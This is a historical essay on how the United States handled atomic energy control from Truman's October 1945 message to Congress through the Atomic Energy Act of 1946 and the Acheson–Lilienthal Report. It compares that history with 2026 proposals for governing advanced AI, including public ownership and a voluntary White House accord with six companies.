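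Truman changed the meaning of some of the words he borrowed from Stimson. Stimson had said that relations with the Soviet Union could have waited on "the slow progress of time" if there had been no bomb. Truman's message never names the Soviet Union, and he applied the phrase to a programme of control among nations in general. Stimson had also said that the United States would bring about an arms race by shutting the Soviets out. Truman said that a race might follow if governments failed to overcome the difficulties of reaching an agreement, which placed no particular responsibility on Washington.

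### What Truman asked Congress to do

About two-thirds of the message, in the Truman Library's text, concerns domestic law, which Truman called "the first and most urgent step". The war had left the government with two huge plants and a large organisation of scientists, engineers and workers. Many of these people were preparing to leave, largely because they were unsure of the project's future. Truman's wartime powers had been enough to build the project, but he wanted a settled policy to hold it together in peacetime.

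Truman asked for an Atomic Energy Commission, whose members the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. It would take over all the government's ores, stockpiles and plants, and could acquire more through voluntary or compulsory purchase, including property abroad. It would conduct research for military, industrial, scientific and medical purposes. It would be illegal to produce, use, import or export atomic materials except on the commission's terms, and anyone who broke its security rules would face penalties.

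Truman also wanted the commission to "interfere as little as possible with private research and private enterprise", which he credited with much of the country's wartime strength. This aim was in tension with government control of every source of atomic energy. He tried to reconcile the two through licences that would give private users access to the commission's property for research and development, under safeguards, if they distributed the peacetime products widely enough to prevent a monopoly. Time doubted that control would stay within these limits, because much ordinary peacetime research overlapped with atomic research. The domestic half of the message was still a bigger break with old ideas than the international half, because Truman proposed a new public body with powers over an entire future industry but proposed talks with other countries.

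Truman presented the message to reporters that afternoon as mainly a domestic measure. According to the Truman Library's *The President's News Conference* (1945), he said that the first part dealt with peacetime control and that another message on the bomb would later take up control for wartime use. He did not tell the reporters that the message he had just sent to Congress already proposed giving up the use and development of the bomb "if possible".

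### The argument for talks

Truman began his case for international control by noting that scientists almost unanimously believed the essential theory was already widely known, and largely agreed that foreign research would catch up with American theory in time. He said the hope of civilization lay in international arrangements to renounce the bomb, if possible, and to direct atomic energy and future scientific information towards peaceful uses. He conceded that these arrangements would be hard to work out, but warned that the alternative might be an arms race that ended in disaster. The discussions therefore could not safely wait until the United Nations was able to deal with the subject.

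Truman's message did not explain why knowing the theory would lead to a race. A country that knew the theory still needed the plants, so to show that a race was likely, Truman had to say that other countries could build them and would want to. Patterson had given him an expert estimate on the first point, and Stimson had explained the second, but Truman used neither. Without a date by which another country could have a bomb, Congress could not judge how urgent the matter was. Negotiations had to begin almost immediately if the Soviets were four years from a bomb, but Krug's six months of cooling off would do little harm if they were twenty years away.

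Stimson's answer was that the damage to trust began at once, however long the Soviets took to build a bomb, because they were drawing conclusions from American behaviour in 1945. Truman could hardly make this argument to Congress without discussing the Soviet Union. Leaving it out may have been tactful, but it meant his message lacked the best reason for hurrying.

When Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949, he quoted the message's two sentences about theory to show that he had expected it. *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* notes that he did not add that scientists had almost unanimously warned that the American monopoly would be very short. The sentences he quoted were accurate, but they did not indicate when a test would come.

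Truman said that the talks would not involve "disclosures relating to the manufacturing processes" for the bomb and would deal only with the terms on which countries could safely work together and exchange scientific information. This looks inconsistent with his call for new ideas, since governments ordinarily kept the production methods of new weapons secret, but even those who most wanted an agreement agreed on withholding them at the start. Acheson had advised against substantial disclosures, and Patterson had stressed that Stimson did not propose to reveal how to make the weapon. A government can reasonably refuse to hand over bomb designs before it can check what the recipients do with them.

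Truman's omission of Stimson's proposed halt is harder to defend. If the theory was already widely known, exchanging it gave the Soviet Union little new. Stimson had wanted to offer something more valuable without revealing any manufacturing secret: the United States would stop making bombs and lock up the existing ones. Truman mentioned renunciation as a distant goal but did not say what the United States would do to bring it about. A Soviet reader would have learned that the Americans wanted an agreement, would keep their methods secret, and would talk to their wartime partners in the project before anyone else.

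Truman also wanted the domestic law passed "regardless of the course of discussions" abroad. His concern about losing the project's staff was a good reason for speed. But passing the law first carried a risk, because it let Congress set limits on the negotiations before they had begun. When a House committee took up the administration's bill on 8 October, some members immediately raised the issue of foreign disclosure. A California Republican complained that nothing in the bill stopped the president from bartering the secret away in a few months. A Texas congressman demanded an amendment forbidding the transfer of such information.

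### Reactions in the American and Soviet press

Time welcomed the message as a sign that somebody had finally begun to deal with specifics. Its writer said the paragraph about theoretical knowledge "changed everything", because the president had admitted that there was no lasting secret to keep or share. The magazine expected the American lead to last only two or three years, and American bargaining power to shrink with every month without an agreement. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago estimated that other countries would need two to five years, since the official Smyth report had already shown which methods could produce a bomb.

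Others offered more specific advice. The columnist Walter Lippmann argued that the more quickly and thoroughly the United States shared its information, the more easily it could follow what other countries were doing with it. Ely Culbertson, a bridge expert who had taken up international affairs, wanted a new world organisation, separate from the United Nations, with the power to monitor atomic production and enough atomic weapons to defeat an aggressor. His plan dealt with enforcement, which Truman had not addressed, but it would have required the United States to give bombs to an organisation that did not exist.

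Soviet commentators had said almost nothing about the bomb until then. In the Moscow magazine *New Times*, A. Sokolov mocked "atom democracy", some Americans' belief that a monopoly on the bomb would help them spread their idea of democracy. He was commenting on American opinion in general, not replying to Truman's proposal.

The Soviet news agency TASS (1945) gave officials a much fuller picture in a secret digest dated 12 October. It covered the argument over Truman's press conference of 8 October at Tiptonville, Tennessee, and his refusal to share the know-how. It quoted a Washington newspaper that called the statement badly thought out. The newspaper expected the Russians to see it as an attempt to pressure them and to work on a bomb "with redoubled energy". It also feared that the United States would then be in a race without the consolation of having tried to prevent one.

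The same digest reported Groves's testimony to Congress. He thought any other country would need five to twenty years and would face industrial rather than scientific difficulties. Some of the equipment could come only from the United States or possibly Switzerland, so a country that tried to buy it would reveal what it was doing. Compton, the Chicago physicist, guessed that other countries would be able to use atomic weapons in five years and would be fully armed with them perhaps by 1955. He saw no reason to reveal secrets without getting valuable information in return, but did not expect secrecy to delay a determined competitor much. The digest shows what Soviet officials could read about American policy that month, but not whether any of it changed their plans. The Soviet bomb project was already under way.

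### From Tiptonville to Navy Day

At Tiptonville, Truman publicly committed himself to keeping the know-how, which made the talks seem less important than they had five days earlier. He also told the reporters that Byrnes, the Secretary of State, would lead the atomic negotiations. Byrnes had just returned from London, where the Soviets had refused to be intimidated by the bomb. At one tense moment Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes lost faith in the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but he did not become keen on international control. On 10 October he told Forrestal and Patterson that he would urge Truman to procrastinate. Shortly afterwards Bush described the whole subject as "in a thoroughly chaotic condition".

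The three secretaries returned to the subject on 23 October. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes said that Truman had mentioned a coming visit by Attlee but had expressed no views on what they should discuss. Truman had told Congress nearly three weeks earlier that the matter was urgent, and Attlee was due in about three weeks.

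Byrnes also described a visit from Oppenheimer, who thought that the United States should have approached Stalin a month earlier and that Congress should delay its legislation. Truman had put these steps in the opposite order. Byrnes had told Oppenheimer that a great scientist did not necessarily know the facts of international affairs, and that responsibility lay with the president and Byrnes himself. Patterson still favoured Stimson's memorandum. He described it as resting on goodwill, an exchange of information and a "right of visitation", although the memorandum includes no such right.

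Byrnes said that cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. American representatives already had trouble moving around and getting information in Romania and Bulgaria, he said, and could expect much worse in the Soviet Union. He had told Oppenheimer this, and Oppenheimer finally admitted that the situation was pretty bad.

Byrnes saw little point in approaching Stalin early, since inspection seemed impossible at the time. He had other reasons for wanting delay, but this objection exposed the main weakness of Stimson's plan. Another paper published by the Office of the Historian extends the problem to any country with an atomic industry, for which "no realistic system of inspection and control is as yet apparent". The paper nevertheless recommended continuing to look for one, because without control an arms race was certain.

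On 27 October Truman gave a Navy Day speech in Central Park, New York, which the Office of the Historian's *Introductory note* lists as a restatement of American foreign policy. He promised to support the United Nations, but also never again to give up the country's military superiority. The United States would hold the bomb as a "sacred trust" for all mankind. A trustee looks after something for others but decides alone what to do with it, whereas Stimson had wanted to give the Soviet Union and Britain a say in whether anyone used the bomb at all.

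### Bush's plan and the three-power declaration

With Attlee's visit a week away, the administration still had no proposal. Byrnes asked Bush for one on 3 November, and Bush sent it two days later. OSTI describes three stages in his plan. First, all countries would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, including on industrial uses, and set up a system of inspection. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, with inspectors checking that nobody diverted material to bombs. As a first move, the United States and Britain would invite the Soviet Union to join in proposing a scientific agency under the United Nations to run the programme.

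The stages would let the United States avoid choosing between trusting the Soviets immediately and refusing to deal with them until they changed. Each side would risk a little, observe what the other did, and stop if disappointed. For example, if the Soviets kept foreign scientists out of their laboratories, the United States would learn this before it had disclosed anything about production. But the stage dealing with weapons came last, so each side could keep building them in the meantime.

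Byrnes noticed this and asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested that the United States go on making fissile material but announce, at a suitable point in the talks, that it would not assemble the material into bombs. It would store the material as bars for later use in power stations and, once inspection was working, invite inspectors to look at it. They argued that this would show good faith because the United States could not use that material in a sudden attack. The drawback was that the country would need time to prepare if it later wanted to turn the bars into bombs.

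This concession was modest but practical, since inspectors could see and count metal bars. It was much smaller than Stimson's. American production of fissile material would continue, the stock would keep growing, and a government that changed its mind could convert it into bombs. Bush and Groves also did not say what to do with existing bombs.

Bush's larger departure from Stimson was to put the negotiations in the United Nations, which Stimson had specifically warned against. Byrnes and Truman both liked the plan, and OSTI suggests that it particularly appealed to Byrnes because it removed any immediate need to deal with the Soviets on substance.

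The British and Canadians accepted its main points, and on 15 November the three leaders issued a joint declaration that Bush had largely drafted. In the Truman Library's text, they acknowledged that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. They offered to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would fully reciprocate, but would hold back industrial details until there were safeguards.

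The declaration gave the proposed UN commission four subjects on which to make specific proposals:

- extending the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends between all countries
- controlling atomic energy far enough to ensure that countries used it only for peaceful purposes
- eliminating atomic weapons, and other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments
- protecting countries that kept the agreement against those that broke it, through inspection and other means

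The commission would work in stages, and success in each would build the confidence needed for the next. The leaders suggested starting with exchanges of scientists and scientific information, then surveying raw materials in full. In Bush's plan, the second stage had been an exchange of industrial information. Replacing it with the survey made the early stages safer for the United States but gave other countries less reason to take part.

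The declaration was the first major result of the policy Truman had announced, and he had reached it in the way Acheson and Stimson feared. Stimson had expected some discussion with the British before an approach to Moscow, but the Soviets received a public scheme that the three wartime partners had already agreed on. The leaders committed themselves to more than Truman had in October, specifying inspection as well as renunciation and proposing an institution to work out the details.

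### The Moscow agreement

In December Byrnes took the proposal to a meeting of the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow. Conant and Benjamin Cohen, the State Department's counselor, went with him. The Soviets had put atomic energy last on the agenda, according to OSTI's *international control*. The American delegation circulated its paper on 18 December, and the ministers began discussing it four days later.

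Molotov accepted most of the proposal. The Office of the Historian's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record that he agreed to a UN commission and to a joint proposal from the five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada. But he wanted the council to direct the commission, because the charter gave the council the main responsibility for peace and security. Under the Soviet draft, the commission would report to the council, which would pass the reports on to the General Assembly only "in the appropriate cases". The council would also approve the commission's rules of procedure.

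Byrnes was pleased with Molotov's apparent cooperation and asked for a night to study the changes. The next day he agreed that the commission should report to the Security Council but suggested changes to other parts of the Soviet text, as the Office of the Historian's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) show. The ministers concluded their agreement on 26 December.

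Because the commission was under the Security Council, any permanent member could veto action on its reports. This made little practical difference, because the commission could only make recommendations and no treaty could bind the Soviet Union unless it signed. A control plan that the Soviet Union disliked would have failed even under the American draft. But the arrangement did ensure that the argument over any plan would go to the Security Council.

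The outcome also counts partly against Stimson's prediction that the Soviets would show little favour to a proposal from an international group, since they accepted this one within days. But they agreed only to a procedure. Nobody at the Moscow meeting asked them to stop work on a bomb or open a laboratory, so the meeting did not test whether they would have accepted actual control.

The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, according to *Disarmament Negotiations*, an official American chronology. Truman had told Congress sixteen weeks earlier that talks could not safely wait for the United Nations to start functioning, but in effect they had waited. The United States still had no detailed plan to put before the commission, and Truman did not ask the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the country there until March.

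### How far Truman meant it

Historians disagree about how committed Truman was to the policy he announced. OSTI concludes that he never fully committed himself to Stimson's proposal. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* similarly says that Truman promised to take Russia into his confidence but that his position was "not hard and fast". It is more hopeful, though, about what the Stimson–Acheson approach might have achieved. Alex Wellerstein's recent book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, gives more weight to Truman's own horror of the bomb.

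There is good evidence that Truman took the danger seriously. He chose strong language when a dull message about plants and licences would have been easier to get through Congress. He told the Cabinet that a lasting peace required mutual trust with the Soviet Union and Britain. The public and Congress firmly opposed sharing secrets, so if he had made Stalin an open offer, he might have lost the domestic law as well as the agreement.

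Public opinion cannot explain everything Truman did, though. He was still free to decide privately what he wanted from Attlee and to give the negotiations to someone other than Byrnes. He also did not try to correct the mistaken belief that Stimson wanted to hand over the bomb, and at Tiptonville he encouraged it by presenting the issue as whether to share "our secret". Horror of the bomb would explain his warnings to Congress, but it would not by itself give him a view on inspection or on what to offer Moscow first.

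One reading that fits the record is that Truman accepted Stimson's account of the danger without settling on a remedy, then let the people around him choose one. On that reading, the message was a sincere warning with little plan behind it. This would also explain why the policy changed so much between September and December, as it passed from Stimson to Acheson, Byrnes and Bush.

It is unclear whether a firmer Truman could have got an agreement. Stimson's offer would have given Stalin a reason to talk, and a refusal would have done the United States little harm, since the offer did not involve handing over any designs. But Stalin already had a bomb project and good intelligence on the American one, and a halt without inspection would have let him continue in secret. A halt with inspection would have required him to open a closed country to foreigners before he had a bomb of his own. Truman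 never proposed either version to him, so the evidence from 1945 cannot show which he would have refused.

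## Domestic control and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The domestic half of Truman's request became law on 1 August 1946, ten months after he made it. Congress first considered a bill that would have left the armed forces with a large say over atomic energy, but it passed a different one that created a civilian US Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country. Some writers now want governments to own or direct the most powerful AI systems in a similar way. The United States has so far chosen a one-page voluntary agreement with six companies.

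### The May–Johnson and McMahon bills

War Department lawyers wrote the first bill, which was named the May-Johnson bill after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. May had it sent straight to the House Military Affairs Committee, which he chaired. Bush, Conant and Groves testified there, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg held the bill up, which gave its opponents time to organise. In December Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a rival bill.

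The two bills differed most over the role of the armed forces. The May–Johnson bill provided for part-time commissioners and allowed serving officers to be among them, so the War Department could have kept much of its influence over the project. Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as a bill for military control. Truman's administration had backed it, but in a letter to McMahon on 1 February 1946, he asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians" (Truman Library 1946). He would allow former officers to serve, but wanted every member to be a full-time government employee. He preferred three members because larger groups had proved unwieldy.

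The letter also settled a question about ownership that Truman had left open in October, when he wanted both strict public control and as little interference as possible with private enterprise. He wrote that the government must be the only owner and producer of fissile material, because the disadvantages of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else have it. He excluded uranium ore from this rule. Private companies could also develop devices that used atomic energy, but owners of patents on them would have to license them to anyone at a reasonable royalty. The May–Johnson bill left such limits largely to its commission's discretion, whereas Truman confined public ownership to fissile material, which every atomic bomb requires.

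Scientists also objected to the May–Johnson bill's security rules, which carried heavy penalties and covered research. In his letter, Truman asked for "genuine freedom to conduct independent research" and for controls on information that would not stifle science, but he did not say which information should stay secret or how to punish those who disclosed it. The law that came out of McMahon's bill imposed strict secrecy and harsh punishments.

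### The scientists' campaign and the spy scare

Between October and December 1945 about thirty scientists went to Washington to lobby, according to the historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote. They gave interviews, wrote articles and spoke on the radio about the legislation and what the bomb meant for politics in general. Wang thinks they had far more influence than their numbers would suggest. They had less influence with President Truman, who called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after Oppenheimer came to see him in October, and then kept him out of policymaking except for one study in early 1946.

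In February 1946, just as Truman endorsed civilian control, newspapers reported that Soviet spies were operating in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been the confidential source, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that the leak could also have come from the FBI or the Justice Department. The reports raised support for the May–Johnson bill and strengthened Vandenberg's position. In March he secured a formal role for the armed forces in McMahon's bill. Groves later played down the importance of the spying.

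The scare made international control more divisive by linking it to domestic control. Someone who believed that spies were after an American atomic secret had reason to want the Army to guard it at home and to oppose any exchange of information abroad. The scientists lobbying for civilian control were largely the same people calling for an agreement with the Soviet Union, so an attack on their reliability damaged both causes. Public support for international cooperation fell. Even some scientists became more cautious about international control, as rumours spread that the House Un-American Activities Committee was about to investigate staff at Oak Ridge.

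The timing suggests that the domestic fight exhausted the scientists, though this is harder to show. The campaign over the two bills ran from October 1945 to July 1946, the same months in which the American government worked out what to propose to the United Nations, and a small group of volunteers could not give both subjects their full attention. The spy reports and Truman's choice of Baruch as negotiator both caught them unprepared. But Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the scientists' weak response to their distance from decision-makers, which rest would not have changed. The campaign also gave the scientists an audience for their views on international control that they might not have found otherwise.

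After much manoeuvring, the House passed McMahon's bill 265 to 79 on 20 July, and the two chambers agreed on a compromise text six days later.

### The commission and the armed forces

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) gave the commission five members, not three. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent, and they could have no other job. The Act does not require them to be civilians, but Truman's letter had pointed to statutes dating from 1870 that already embodied the principle of reserving such posts for civilians. Congress lifted the old restrictions on officers for only one post, the director of the commission's Division of Military Application, who had to be a member of the armed forces.

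The armed forces could also influence the civilian commission through a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy Departments. The commission had to consult the committee on anything it considered relevant to military uses, including the storage of bombs and the control of information about them. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and either secretary could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final.

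The president also had to decide at least once a year how much fissile material the commission should produce and whether it should make bombs. He could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces held nearly all the weapons from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, but the Act did not specify who could order the use of nuclear weapons.

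### Fissile material, secrecy and patents

Under the Act, all fissile material in the United States belonged to the commission, including any that a private laboratory later made. Only the commission could own plants that produced it, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the commission's plants under contract, as they had during the war, but they had to accept frequent inspections. The commission was to distribute material widely for research and medicine, in amounts too small for a weapon. It controlled ore more loosely, requiring licences only after the ore had been mined.

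Before the commission could license any industrial use of atomic energy, it had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president would send the report to Congress, which then had ninety days to act before the commission could issue the first licence. The commission also had to refuse or restrict licences that would help anyone build a monopoly.

The Act's rules on information were more novel. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material, and on using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Ordinary information becomes secret only when an official decides that it needs protection, but information in these fields was secret from the moment someone thought of it, whether or not that person worked for the government, and stayed secret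 until the commission released it. A history of classification at the Federation of American Scientists calls the Act the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information, and the only one apart from its 1954 successor.

The maximum penalty for disclosing restricted data was death, if a jury recommended it and the offender had meant to injure the United States. Someone who disclosed the data without that intent, but with reason to believe it would help a foreign country, could go to prison for up to ten years. The Act also directed the commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas" on which science depends. A physicist with a new idea about reactors had to work out whether the secrecy rules or the policy of free exchange applied, and only violating the secrecy rules could lead to prison.

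Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, and compensated the owners of existing ones. Inventors in these fields had to report their discoveries to the commission, generally within sixty days. For civil uses, the commission could open a patent to every licensed user in return for a royalty, much as Truman had asked, so owners could not block the use of their inventions.

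Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and no more than five of each nine from one party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Voters could not judge work that the secrecy rules kept from them, and the committee partly solved this problem by allowing eighteen elected members to ask about it on their behalf.

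### The end of sharing with Britain

The new restrictions also applied to Britain and Canada, America's wartime partners. The Act stopped them from receiving any information, which caused a serious rift with Britain, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised in their secret Hyde Park agreement to keep cooperating after the war, but Truman ignored it once he learned of it, as Zaidi and Dafoe note. Many members of Congress probably did not realise they were voting to break a promise. Britain had already restarted its own bomb programme and now had to continue without American data.

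The Act also limited what American negotiators could offer the Soviet Union. It barred the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective safeguards existed. A president who thought an early exchange would build trust would therefore have needed a majority in both chambers first. The declaration of November 1945 had set a similar condition but left governments to judge when it was met. The Act did provide that any later treaty would override it, and Truman had asked for a commission that could carry out an international agreement at once. He had risked limiting his negotiators when he asked for the domestic law regardless of how the talks went, though the American plan was already before the United Nations when he signed the Act.

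Congress soon found the ban on sharing restricted data too strict. In 1951 it passed Public Law 235, which allowed some of this data to go to other countries if the president approved and the Joint Committee was informed.

### The case for public ownership of AI

In his August 2026 essay *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues that governments should treat AI as they treated the bomb. He starts from a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the most powerful models may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes or cars, which inspection and engineering standards can make safe enough. Daalder reasons that if this is true, a private company should not own such a model, just as it should not own a warhead. He does not expect companies to hold back on their own, because each fears that a less careful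 rival will overtake it, and governments have the same fear about each other.

Daalder admits he has no simple solution. His one concrete suggestion, which he calls outlandish, is that Amodei and Anthropic's investors sell the company to the European Union so that development could continue under a public owner committed to regulation.

Daalder's argument is strongest on the conflict of interest. A company that sells access to a model loses money when it withholds the model, however sincere its leaders are about the danger. His case for public ownership is weaker. In two of his examples, civil nuclear plants and new medicines, governments license and inspect private companies. The United States moved in that direction, allowing companies to own reactors from 1954 and the fuel from 1964. Public ownership lasted for weapons, so his case depends on whether an advanced model is more like a warhead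 or a reactor, and Amodei raises the likeness to a warhead as a possibility for the near future. Daalder also writes that the barriers to building advanced AI are falling every month. If so, buying one company would leave the others, and their successors, free to carry on.

In 1946 the American government already owned the plants, material and designs for the bomb because it had paid for them, so the Act mainly transferred them from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress promised compensation for private property, but there was little to take. Zaidi and Dafoe list private development of AI first among its differences from nuclear technology, and expect companies to go on advancing AI whatever governments do. Daalder cites estimates that a sale of shares in Anthropic could raise a trillion dollars or more. To take over AI, a government would have to find sums of that order or seize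 the companies, and would then be running a general-purpose technology that much of the economy already relied on.

This removes the main reason the 1946 monopoly was easy to establish, which was that Congress could forbid private production of fissile material without closing any business that depended on it. Public ownership is still possible, since governments have nationalised large industries before.

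### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed that the United States race to acquire advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, described the competition over AI as "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article by the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (29 September 2026), quotes both and argues that nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray.

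Using the Manhattan Project as a model for AI is nearly the opposite of Daalder's proposal, though both would give the state a larger role. The project was a secret programme to build a weapon before an enemy did, and it had no public rules because the public did not know about it. Congress passed the 1946 Act to bring what the project had built under civilian law. Anyone who takes the project as a model adopts its race against an enemy, and would still need to say what should take the Act's place for AI.

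The government's actions since then also look little like the original. In late 2025 Trump signed an order for a "Genesis Mission", which directed the Department of Energy and other science agencies to adopt AI. Wright and White House officials then met representatives of 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*. Groves had hired companies to build government plants to the government's orders, whereas in the Genesis Mission the government is adopting a technology that the companies already have.

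Gibbons thinks writers on the subject have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She wants to give the government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A programme to acquire the technology as fast as possible would work against that, and officials who believed they were in a race would struggle to justify a pause for safety.

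She finds the nuclear comparison useful on command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The head of a frontier AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people, though the harm would come later and less directly, through large-scale misuse. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, according to polling she cites, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on it.

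Her point also suggests that public ownership is not a complete answer. The 1946 Act took the bomb away from the generals and let the president decide on its production, but it did not prevent one person from gaining control over its use. A president at least has to face voters, and the commission had to answer the Joint Committee's questions. Besides changing the owner, an AI law on the same pattern would have to specify who, other than the person in charge, must agree before a dangerous system goes into use.

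### The White House accord

On the day Gibbons's article appeared, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by the models to get into technical systems
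- an internal team to make sure that the controls work and to fix problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the auditors' reports

The accord is voluntary. It adds no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it "morally binding". Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

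| | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Statute | Voluntary commitment |
| Ownership | The commission owns all fissile material | Companies keep their models |
| Who decides what to build | The president, at least once a year for bombs | Each company |
| Who checks | Commission inspectors and the FBI, with oversight by a committee of Congress | An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |
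| Penalties | Fines, prison and, in extreme cases, death | None in law |

The accord followed an earlier attempt by the administration to examine models before their public release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That scheme was also voluntary, but it gave government staff a chance to test models themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), sees the accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards what Trump called self-policing.

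On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group reportedly adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. In an interview quoted by the conservative outlet RedState in *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Clayton said the group had also set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord.

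The commitments became more definite on 3 December, when officials met the signatories again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines in the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards and would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

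These dates let outsiders see whether a company has done what it promised, which the one-page text did not. The first fell only three months after the signing, while Congress took ten months to pass the 1946 Act. But a company can meet every deadline and still set itself weak standards, because it writes the standards, chooses the auditor and receives the findings. If an auditor found a serious fault in a profitable model shortly before its release, the company would still decide under the accord whether to release it.

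Congress could still pass a law on AI. It acknowledged in the first section of the 1946 Act that atomic energy involved "unknown factors" and that any legislation would need revision, but it passed the Act anyway. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend the federal government's role in regulating it. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline.

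## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and control of materials

While Congress debated who should control atomic energy in the United States, five State Department consultants worked out how an international body might control it worldwide. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and would leave other atomic work to countries and companies. The State Department published their plan in March 1946, and it became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Some proposals for AI apply the same logic to advanced chips instead of uranium.

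Byrnes had appointed a committee in January to prepare for the talks in the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson chaired it, and the other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy. They decided they needed a plan before they could judge controls, so they appointed a board of consultants to write one. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that ran dams and power stations. The other members were Oppenheimer and three executives, from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. All five consultants had helped to run large technical organisations, and their plan reads more like a design for a company than for a police force.

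In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the board recalled that it had at first expected only to list alternatives without recommending any. It visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, met almost continuously from late February, and reached unanimous agreement in under eight weeks. The plan leaked quickly, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), and the official edition followed. Byrnes presented it as a basis for public discussion and did not adopt it as policy.

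### Why inspection alone would fail

The board first studied in some detail the idea most people had started with in 1945, a treaty banning the bomb, with inspectors to catch violators. It rejected the idea because plants for power and plants for bombs are largely the same. If every country may run such plants and promises only not to make bombs, an inspector who finds a working reactor still has to find out where the plutonium is going and what the owner means to do with it later.

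The board consulted a technical committee of Manhattan Project scientists on what inspectors would need. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from ore to weapon, and every alternative route between the stages, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. They would also have to know as much about the work as the people doing it. An agency that only inspected would fall behind in that knowledge, and the board pointed out that nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

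Barnard and colleagues gave even more weight to the human difficulties. By one estimate, a single nationally run diffusion plant like the one at Oak Ridge would need 300 inspectors. They would have to read the instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few able scientists would want the job, and the board thought it might attract the sort of man who had joined the prohibition squads of the 1920s. Citizens, probably including Americans as much as anyone, would resent foreigners prying into their factories, and each visit would amount to an official accusation of bad faith.

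A ban could also encourage the cheating it was meant to prevent. A government that suspected its neighbour would have a strong reason to start secret work of its own as insurance. Countries were already competing fiercely for uranium, and the board expected this competition to become much worse than the rivalry over oil.

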